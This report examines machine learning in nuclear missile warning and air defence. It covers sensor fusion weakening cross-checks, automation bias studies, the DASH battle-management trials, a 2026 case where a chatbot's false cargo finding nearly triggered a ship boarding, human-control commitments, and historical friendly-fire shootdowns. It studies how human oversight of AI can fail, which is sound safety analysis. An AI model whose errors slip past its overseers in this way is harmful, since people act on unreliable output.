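An enemy can look for such weaknesses on purpose. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a patch that fools thermal-camera detectors by changing how strongly a surface gives off heat. Earlier methods mostly relied on fixed cooling or heating and worked poorly when moved from one type of detector to another. That helps armed forces somewhat, since an enemy who can't examine a secret model has to guess its type. But deception makes a second sensor a less reliable check. Sunlight that confuses a satellite will rarely confuse a radar in the same minute, whereas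 an enemy can try to fool both at once.

The last difficulty is that nobody can read how a learned model reaches a warning as they could read a rule. The German research institute bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* concludes that in the time available, staff "can only believe what the machine delivers". The Cold War record doesn't support so strong a claim. The officers who dismissed the best-known false alarms did so by checking the software's output against other evidence, not by working out how the software had produced it. A crew could do the same with a learned model if the system still showed them that evidence.

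Not knowing why a model raised a false alarm does more harm afterwards, when engineers try to correct the error. Messmer writes that neural networks' decisions cannot always be replicated. Engineers can usually rerun a stored model on the same data and get the same answer, but this won't lead them to a faulty line of code they can fix.

DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Pentagon's September 2026 request for AI software, requires "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance" (a record of where the data came from). It also calls for documentation of the models and their training and test data. Provenance is probably the most useful of these to a warning crew. By Blair's timings, the crew has about three minutes between the satellite's detection and the first report, which is enough to read a list of sensors but hardly a long explanation.

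### How fusion turns two checks into one

A warning system can combine satellite and radar data in two ways. In late fusion, it analyses each sensor's data separately, and a person or a program compares the two results. In early fusion, one model analyses all the data together and gives a single result. Early fusion can detect a faint object that neither sensor would report alone, and it can keep working if one sensor drops out. But an officer who receives only the combined result may not be able to tell whether the sensors agreed.

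The freak reflection in the toy example shows how a machine-learning model's error can override the radar check. If the engineers trained the model on equal numbers of glints and launches, a score of 20 means that such a flash is e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely to come from a launch as from a glint. Suppose the radars, which would detect 99 per cent of attacks, find nothing. That divides the odds of an attack by about 100. If the odds that day began at one in a million, as in the earlier example of two sensors, a fusion program that multiplies everything together gets 485,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000,000, or odds of nearly five to one. It would report an attack with 83 per cent confidence while the radars detected no missiles. The multiplication is correct, but the model's extreme overconfidence has outweighed the radar evidence that should have exposed its error. A rule that each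 sensor must separately report the attack would have stopped the alarm.

Timing can hide the same problem. Until the missiles rise into the radars' view, a score labelled "fused" on the screen is based on satellite data alone.

Research on robots and cars confirms that fusing a corrupted sensor with a sound one can give worse results than using the sound one alone (*Perception Beyond the Visible*). The same paper reports that leading methods lost 5 to 16 points when sensors failed or drifted out of alignment. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested ten fusion methods for self-driving cars against 16 kinds of corruption and found them highly susceptible, especially when two sources were corrupted together. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on sensors, describes how one sensor can dominate. In one driving system, the satellite navigation signal determined the result when the laser scanner and motion sensor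 were both uncertain, so an attacker who forged that signal controlled the whole system.

Engineers can design against this, as shown by the robot software that gives less weight to a bad camera. The difficulty depends on how the sensor fails. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026), which concerns medical records and scans, points out that a program can remove a missing source exactly, but must first detect that a corrupted one is unreliable. In its tests, corruption lowered a score of roughly 0.87 by only about 0.014, so it doesn't always ruin a fused result. Making a system more robust may also lower its peak performance. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports a clear trade-off between the two in driving software, so a buyer who compares products on clean data would tend to choose the less robust one.

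### What Chinese writings suggest

China is the clearest case in which outsiders worry that fusion may replace dual phenomenology. The Pentagon judged in December 2025 that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to support a counterstrike before an enemy's first warheads explode. It is unclear whether China's procedures require both kinds of sensor to report an attack separately.

Machine learning could make a wrong warning harder to catch, according to Richter and Tom (2026) in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. Researchers at units linked to a Chinese missile test complex have worked on fusing data from several sensors to make missile detection faster and more automatic. Others connected to the armed forces have used AI to combine different sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics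 into one output. Richter and Tom argue that this can make it harder to trace a detection back to a particular sensor, and that officers short of time may rely on a confident combined output instead of waiting for two systems to agree. They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the writers worried mainly about missed threats, an emphasis American military analysts did not share.

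Some of Richter and Tom's evidence points the other way. In the armed forces' newspaper in 2021, an expert cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Researchers linked to the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Richter and Tom read this research as a preference for technical fixes over political or procedural ones that would slow the response.

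They also say that fusing data does not prove that China lacks a two-sensor rule, and that nobody outside can judge this with high confidence. That caution fits the evidence better than their summary, where they say China "likely lacks" the safeguard. Journal articles show what researchers are trying to build, but a rule about when officers may treat an attack as confirmed would be in an operational order, which China would have good reason to keep secret.

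Richter and Tom list signs that would change their view, including evidence that fused results are used only as advice and not as the basis for using nuclear weapons, "dual algorithms" with a separate AI assessment for each type of sensor, and more discussion of false alarms by political leaders. They found few of these signs in Chinese journals. Separate algorithms would be a sensible design for any nuclear state, including the United States. From the provenance that DIU demands, an officer could see that a satellite and a radar both contributed to an alert, but not whether the radar alone would have raised one.

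### Would abstaining or separate models help?

An abstaining model gives no answer when its confidence falls below a set level and passes the case to a person. For doubtful cases, this cuts *N*, the time to notice a possible mistake in the time condition, almost to zero. It does not help with confident errors, which include the freak reflection, unless engineers add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. The experiments above suggest that such checks help, sometimes a lot, but that nobody can be sure in advance which unfamiliar inputs they will catch.

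Abstention can also give the crew much more work in wartime. Suppose a model handles 10,000 harmless events and passes on 1 per cent, leaving the crew 100 to examine. If a war brings new missiles, jamming and burning oil depots, and the model passes on 20 per cent, the crew has 2,000 to examine. Someone also has to decide beforehand what happens while a case waits. The safer default is to sound the alarm at a base within range of regional missiles, but to wait for the other sensor in strategic warning.

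Using a separate model for each sensor restores more of the cross-check that fusion removes, because an officer can again see whether the satellite and the radar agree. It also means missing some launches. Suppose each of two sensors independently makes a launch 90 per cent likely, starting from even odds. Together they make it about 99 per cent likely (9 × 9, or odds of 81 to 1), but a rule that requires 95 per cent from each would reject it. Commanders could reasonably accept such misses in strategic warning but not in a theatre. The same system could send fused alerts to the shelters and require separate verdicts before anyone confirmed a nuclear attack.

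Two models that run on different sensors can still make the same mistakes. If both were trained on data from the same simulation, one wrong assumption about how an attack looks could mislead both, and even a small share of common errors removes most of the value of a second alarm. Engineers would need to separate the training data as well as the software. They could also add a check that doesn't use machine learning, as the gas-plume researchers did. For a ballistic missile, the obvious check is whether the track follows a possible flight path and ends on the ground. Similar reasoning identified the Moon as the source of a false warning in 1960. This check wouldn't work for cruise missiles or bombers, because they can change course. Richter and Tom note that satellites also have trouble detecting them by their heat.

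## Do the people on watch catch the machine's mistakes?

Separate satellite and radar assessments help only if someone acts when they conflict. Officials usually answer worries about AI by promising that a person will make the final decision, but that does not show how often the person would catch an error. The public evidence, none of which concerns crews watching for missiles, comes from experiments (mostly on civilians), US Air Force trials of planning software, and a near-miss at sea.

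### What it takes to overrule a system

To catch a machine's mistake, an operator needs time to question the output, other information to check it against, the authority to act on any doubt, and experience of how the system goes wrong. In June 1980 the American command posts could check warnings against direct sensor data, but any indication of attack was still enough to put the bombers on alert. Petrov knew in 1983 that the Soviet satellites had raised false alarms before. American Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 had only seconds to question a system that had misidentified allied aircraft.

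Of the conditions that help crews catch errors, experience is the one better software is most likely to erode. NORAD's officers evaluated 255 possible threats in 1983, about five a week. If a learned classifier had removed 95 per cent of them, 13 would have remained, and five crews sharing the watch would each have seen two or three a year. Crews could practise on simulated alarms, but only on separate computers, because test data on live computers caused the false warnings of 1978 and 1979.

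Good software also sets a high bar for the person checking it. Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects, and *v* the share of right outputs that the operator rejects by mistake. Without an operator, the error rate is *e*. With one, it is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*v*

The operator's rejections lower the overall error rate only if the operator is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one, where *e* is the software's error rate. If the software is wrong one time in ten, the operator must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong output. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, the operator must be more than 99 times as likely.

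An operator has good reason to trust an accurate system. Suppose the software produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. If the operator rejects 60 of the wrong outputs and 2 per cent of the 9,900 right ones, 40 wrong outputs are accepted and 198 right ones are rejected, which makes 238 errors. Accepting every output would have left 100.

However, the formula gives all errors equal weight. In strategic warning, a false alarm does far more harm than a short delay, so the operator in the example is still worth having. The case for a human check is much weaker in theatre warning, unless the crew can send the alert first and check it afterwards.

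### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on it in a military setting. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on how hard the task was and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

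A short course on AI could therefore lead a wary crew to trust AI too much. But the survey respondents were members of the public with no training on a real system and nothing at stake, so the survey is better evidence about how trust develops than about how often a crew would make mistakes.

Defense One (2026) pointed to two newer studies of chatbots. Shaw and Nave, at the Wharton business school, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right. In the first of three experiments, people with access to the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Neither time pressure nor payment for correct answers removed the effect.

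On those figures, a chatbot that was right more than three-eighths of the time would raise the average score (25 × 3/8 equals 15 × 5/8). An armed force that measured only average performance would correctly conclude that the software helped. But all the harm occurs when the machine is wrong, and those cases matter most in missile warning.

The other study, by Batista and Griffiths at Princeton, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind some numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted what the person already believed. People given examples from an unbiased sample found the rule about five times as often as those using the ordinary chatbot. An analyst who asks a chatbot about a suspicion may likewise get answers that support it rather than test it. Defense One also quoted a warning that such tools can discourage experienced analysts from using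 the gut feeling that helps them recognise rare exceptions.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For one group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the other group. The sample is small, but these were experts working in their own field.

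Most people in these studies could check the machine only against their own reasoning, whereas the officers who dismissed the Cold War alarms could look at sensor data, a picture or a blank map. The experiments are therefore a fair guide to how well a crew that receives one fused verdict would catch errors, but they probably underestimate a crew that still has each sensor's report. They may also overestimate crews in another respect, because wrong advice was common in the laboratory and people are worse at noticing rare faults.

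### The Air Force's DASH trials

Since mid-2025 the US Air Force has run a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The task is battle management, deciding which aircraft or weapons should deal with which problem. This is closer to matching interceptors to targets than to judging whether a launch is real. The Air Force office that develops its battle management network led the second and third trials. Its partners in the second included a human performance unit of the Air Force's research laboratory and a combat training squadron (Henley, 2025, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*). Henley works for that squadron's wing, so the Air Force organised the trial, took part in it and published the first results.

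| Trial | Software | People without it | Errors in the software's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, August 2025 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | One-thirtieth as many options | Some plans wrong in subtle ways |
| DASH 3, reported January 2026 | Plans in under a minute, 97% of them sound for the best system | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans sound | No invented facts observed |

The speed figures for the second trial come from Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. A general involved in the programme disclosed the errors separately at a conference, saying that people would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure the plans were workable. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. The software teams had only two weeks to build their tools,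 and the general expected the error rate to fall. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted the general's remarks with an Air Force press release from a few days earlier, in which a colonel said the trial had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical".

In the third trial the software seems to have done much better than the people. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* attributes the figures to Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the office that led the trial. But the 97 per cent is for the best of the competing systems, while the 48 per cent is for typical human plans. A fair comparison would use the best system and the best crew, or the average of each. Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations (facts or options made up by the software), which Breaking Defense (2026) called a stark contrast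 with other recent Air Force tests.

Neither trial's headline figures include the time needed to check the plans. Suppose a crew would have drafted three plans and the software offers 30 times as many. If 97 per cent are sound, about three of the 90 are not. A planner who spent 20 seconds on each would need half an hour to check all 90, longer than the 19 minutes people took to write plans themselves. In practice the planner would check only the top few, and so would rely on the software's ranking.

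The published results compare people with software but don't include the share of the software's bad plans that the crews caught, which would be the most useful number for judging oversight. According to ExecutiveGov, a later round in 2026 measured workload, with a Space Force member leading a crew of Air Force battle managers. The Air Force designed the trials so that tools that do well can move to classified networks for operational use. It would be worth measuring the crews' catch rate before that happens.

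### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Part of the report was a chatbot's mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

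Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN account in which four sources said that the military had made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two, and one other source, said that military aircraft were already in the air. Nobody had boarded. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of AI, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

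Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* summarises CNN's reporting on the error. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the material was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

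The second step probably did as much harm as the first. Putting the chatbot's guess in the usual format made it look like the work of a trained analyst, so everyone further along had less reason to doubt it. Several people must have handled the report before the aircraft took off, and they could easily have taken each other's acceptance for confirmation. In terms of the time condition, *N*, the time to notice the mistake, was almost as long as *T*, the time until the boarding. The correction worked because aircraft can turn round, which kept *R* short.

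This account comes from one news organisation, CNN, which relied on anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The claim about starting a war is one person's opinion, although a forced boarding could have led to shooting. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The software was not for missile warning, but the threat software that DIU has asked for would do much the same job, merging classified intelligence reports with other data.

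Officials told CNN there is no single standard for verifying these tools' output, that the technology pressures analysts to work faster, and that younger analysts are more likely to trust it. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reported that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. The senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on 29 October, according to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026).

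The senators want standards to ensure that no intelligence report contains errors generated by AI, which no standard could guarantee. A rule that every report must state where AI contributed and link to the original evidence would be achievable. It would have let the first reader of this report make the check that officials made at the last moment.

### People make mistakes too

The United States made a very similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of confrontation, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. So a false report about a Chinese cargo is not in itself evidence that AI makes intelligence worse. But the chatbot let one analyst produce such a report quickly, and it left less of the evidence visible to others.

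There is a similar dispute over the strike on the school in Minab. The senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error. Both accounts may be right, because people are responsible for keeping the data up to date.

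People also caused some of the false missile warnings, including the Hawaii alert. Machines can catch some mistakes, and NORAD's software check on its outgoing messages was a simple example. Learned models could also check claims written in plain language, for example by flagging a report when the manifest it cites doesn't support its conclusion.

How well a person and a program can catch each other's mistakes depends on whether the person judges the data before seeing the program's answer. Suppose each misses one real launch in ten, and their misses are independent. If they analyse the raw data separately, both miss only one launch in a hundred, and they disagree on 18, which a second person can review. If the person sees the program's answer first and tends to adopt it, the pair misses nearly ten in a hundred, about as many as the program would alone. Separate judgement takes longer because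 the person has to do the whole analysis, but the crews who tracked Iran's missiles in April 2024 already had a second operator look at each track. Replacing that operator with software would save a salary, but it would lose much of the benefit if the first operator could see the software's answer beforehand.

### What the human-control commitments cover

Governments have made several promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises cover the decision to use the weapons, and few cover the warning that decision would be based on.

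| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use | Apparently |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Not mentioned |
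| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems that use AI | Probably |

The joint statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Peru does not mention warning. A month later, Congress passed section 1638, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section names the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. All of these concern the order itself or what happens after the decision. A lawyer could argue that "safeguards" includes a sound warning, but the section sets no test for whether a warning is sound and no penalty.

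The UN resolution goes further, calling on nuclear states to keep command systems that include AI under human control and oversight, and to say so in their published policies. In American usage, nuclear command, control and communications includes the warning satellites and radars. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, and the United States and Russia voted against this one. The Assembly's separate resolutions on military AI cover armed forces in general.

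That leaves the word "informing" in the 2022 review, which Britain and France also accepted that year in a joint paper with the United States. The Biden administration repeated it in rules issued with its National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024. Those rules barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions. The three senators say the Trump administration has revoked the memorandum, and it is unclear whether the rule survives in some other form.

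The narrower promises have a reasonable defence. Computers have sorted warning data since the radar at Thule mistook the Moon for an attack, and literally requiring human control of every step would outlaw systems that have worked for decades. Leaders can also agree on who gives the order much more easily than on how a classifier should behave.

Governments may also find some advantage in removing people. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the public, using an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. The experiments found inconsistent evidence that a nuclear threat is more credible or effective when a machine would carry it out. The public, but not the members of parliament, thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. A survey about an imagined crisis is weak evidence of how a government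 would behave in a real one, and the study concerns launching weapons rather than warning. Still, the results suggest that a state can give up some advantage by promising human control, which is a reason to word the promise precisely.

A precise promise about missile warning might be that no command will treat an attack as confirmed until a named officer with the authority to reject the combined verdict has seen each sensor's own report. A government's own inspectors could check this against logs and exercises, even if foreign governments could not.

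## Can a wrong shot be stopped once a defence system decides to fire?

A crew can often stop a wrong shot before launch but has only seconds to stop it afterwards. An officer checking a strategic warning can wait for radar data, but an air defence crew may have one minute to decide whether to fire and perhaps 20 seconds after launch to change its mind. The best public evidence comes from friendly fire (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces) and the shooting down of airliners. In every case below, the errors came from people, faulty equipment or rule-based software, and no investigator has publicly blamed a learned model.

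### From track to impact

An engagement begins when a radar's computer joins several echoes into a track, the estimated path of one object. Software compares the object's speed, height and direction with stored descriptions of aircraft and missiles. It also sends a coded radio signal, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), that should trigger an automatic reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder. If no reply comes, the aircraft may be an enemy or its transponder may be broken. If the track meets the criteria for a threat, the system recommends a shot and a commander decides whether to order it.

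The times below are rough figures for a missile that averages one kilometre a second, fired at an aircraft 20 kilometres away.

| Step | What can halt it | Time to do so |
|---|---|---|
| Track | An operator or a second radar that exposes a false track | Up to a few minutes |
| Identification | An IFF reply, a flight plan or a call to another unit | About a minute |
| Recommendation | An operator who rejects it | Part of the same minute |
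| Order | A commander who refuses or calls "hold fire" | Seconds |
| Launch | A crew that cancels before the missile leaves | A few seconds at most |
| Guidance | An operator who sends an abort command or cuts off guidance | Under 20 seconds |
| Self-destruct | The abort command, if it arrives before the missile does | The last few seconds |

Suppose a missile will hit an aircraft 20 seconds after launch. An officer hears the pilot's protest at five seconds, takes eight seconds to connect it with the missile and three more to order an abort, and the operator takes another two to send the command. The command goes out 18 seconds after launch, two seconds before impact. If the protest came three seconds later, the missile would hit before the command was sent.

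Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. The SM-2, which American ships fired in two of the cases below, needs the ship's radar to illuminate the target near the end of the missile's flight, so a crew can also stop guiding it. But somebody first has to realise that the target is wrong, and the crew still sees the wrong label that led it to fire.

### Patriot and Aegis modes

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it can't fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Crews can also put the launchers on standby, which prevents firing in either mode.

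Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, thinks the mode suited Safeguard but not the crowded lower air, where mistaken identification is much more likely. He also criticises the mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence the engagement.

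Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, has settings that automate progressively more of an engagement. *Army of None*, a 2018 book by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, describes four. In manual, people control the engagement. In semi-auto the computer prepares part of it, and in Auto SM it prepares more. In both, a person must still act before a missile launches. In Auto-Special the ship fires at any tracked object that meets criteria the commander has set, unless someone intervenes.

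*Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, a paper from the American naval research organisation CNA, treats a ship defending itself at sea as a lower-risk use of autonomy because it is less likely to hit bystanders. Open sea does reduce that risk, but one of the ships described below hit an airliner and the other hit an aircraft from its own carrier.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

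Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), but operators told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship. Rogers had a little under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The missiles then took about 20 seconds to arrive.

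Anyone who read out two successive altitudes could have exposed the error before launch. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so he relied on what people told him in a noisy room during a gun battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that investigators found little fault with Aegis itself, but that finding separates the crew's errors too sharply from the design of their equipment. No officer or sailor was disciplined, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said the Navy would change how cruisers display critical information and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

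### Two Patriot shootings, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As a British Tornado jet descended towards a nearby base, the crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide. It received no identification friend or foe (IFF) reply and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

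The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that several safeguards had failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could have queried a separate, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a voice relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wide picture of the airspace. The rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types used worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, so a descending jet could satisfy it.

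If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Tornado was one of a pair and the other aircraft's IFF worked. A crew with a full data link might have noticed this.

The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's IFF with a live query after take-off and providing a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

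American commanders reacted faster, by keeping launchers on standby so that crews could check a target again before firing. On 2 April this precaution contributed to another death. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a launcher could fire as soon as it was ready, and one did. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and probably locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

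An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew it had engaged an aircraft. The crew could have stopped the missile, but had no reason to while they thought they were shooting at a warhead.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask permission, so this order largely took Patriot out of the war. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's identifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in operational tests when events did not follow the script.

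The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two wrong shots amounted to only one in 20,500 flights, but they were 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. With the same traffic and the same nine missiles, keeping wrong shots to 1 per cent of engagements would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights. The board blamed a "largely automatic" way of operating, designed for heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more control.

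### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, then waited for a counterattack. Later that morning, an Iranian short-range battery near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of operators' role in air defence, discusses the case alongside the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns.

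Iran's official investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had failed to realign the system to north after moving its launcher. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared on the screen to be approaching Tehran from another direction. The operator took it for a hostile target and tried to report it, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required permission. By the Iranian account, less than a minute passed between detection and launch. He fired a second missile about half a minute later.

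Simple measures could have prevented the shootdown, such as checking the launcher's alignment after every move or closing the airspace to airliners. The rule requiring permission to fire was sound, but the launcher could fire without it. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence of premeditation but criticised Iran's account as incomplete. An Iranian court convicted ten members of the armed forces in 2023. Little public evidence exists about technical changes to the batteries, so it's unclear whether an operator who lost contact could still fire today.

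### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet after the two people on board had ejected. The other missed by one or two plane lengths.

The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement that had attacked the ships that night. Some on board believed every friendly aircraft had landed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the faults investigators found. The IFF equipment was not working, and the sailors on watch didn't know. The data link that shares aircraft positions had repeatedly failed. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the early-warning aircraft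 overhead also had radar trouble.

There was time to prevent the shooting when a Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles, unlike in some of the other cases. Investigators concluded that sailors across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

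*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that at about the time of the first launch, the carrier group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The adviser had noticed the problem at once, but the correction never reached anyone who would act on it. The launches were about a minute apart, so a prompt order might have saved the second crew from a near miss.

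Accounts of that second missile differ. The War Zone describes its motor burning out and the missile falling into the sea behind the accelerating jet. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it deactivated before impact, and Fox News had reported earlier that the Navy was examining whether the cruiser switched off the missile's guidance. The public accounts don't establish whether that happened. If the crew did switch it off, this would be the only case here in which people stopped a wrong shot in flight.

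The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that the cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships, and has started 15 training initiatives.

### Kuwait, 2026

CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti "air defenses" had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on the morning of 2 March, the third day of the US war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. The wording suggests a ground battery, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported a day later that people familiar with the case suspected at least one Kuwaiti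 fighter jet was responsible.

*Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) also describes a Kuwaiti jet as responsible. It reports that Iranian pilots told state television in June that their own raid had caused the confusion, a claim they had an obvious motive to make. It was not clear in March whether the F-15s' IFF was on, and there is no public account of what the Kuwaiti pilot saw or how long the pilot had to decide. The Kuwaiti military later mentioned "joint technical measures" without describing them. If a pilot did shoot down all three F-15s, the case is evidence about human misidentification and of little use for judging automatic batteries.

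### What these cases imply for learned systems

Better classification might have prevented some of these shootings. Instead of applying one broad rule, a learned model could have combined the Tornado's descent towards a friendly base, its speed and its companion aircraft. But the model would still have had no IFF reply, and in Tehran it would have had the same false direction. If engineers trained it only on data from working equipment, it might count a missing reply as strong evidence of an enemy. They would need to include broken transponders, misaligned radars and lost data links in the training data, and check that these faults made the model less confident.

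Learned models also raise the risk of repeated errors. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, because people in the same situation often decide differently, whereas a fleet of weapons with the same software may all make it. After each Patriot shooting in 2003, people stopped the system and changed how they used it. Scharre thinks a version that nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft. He also cites an F-16 pilot who, soon after the Tornado's loss, destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked on to his aircraft, though nobody died.

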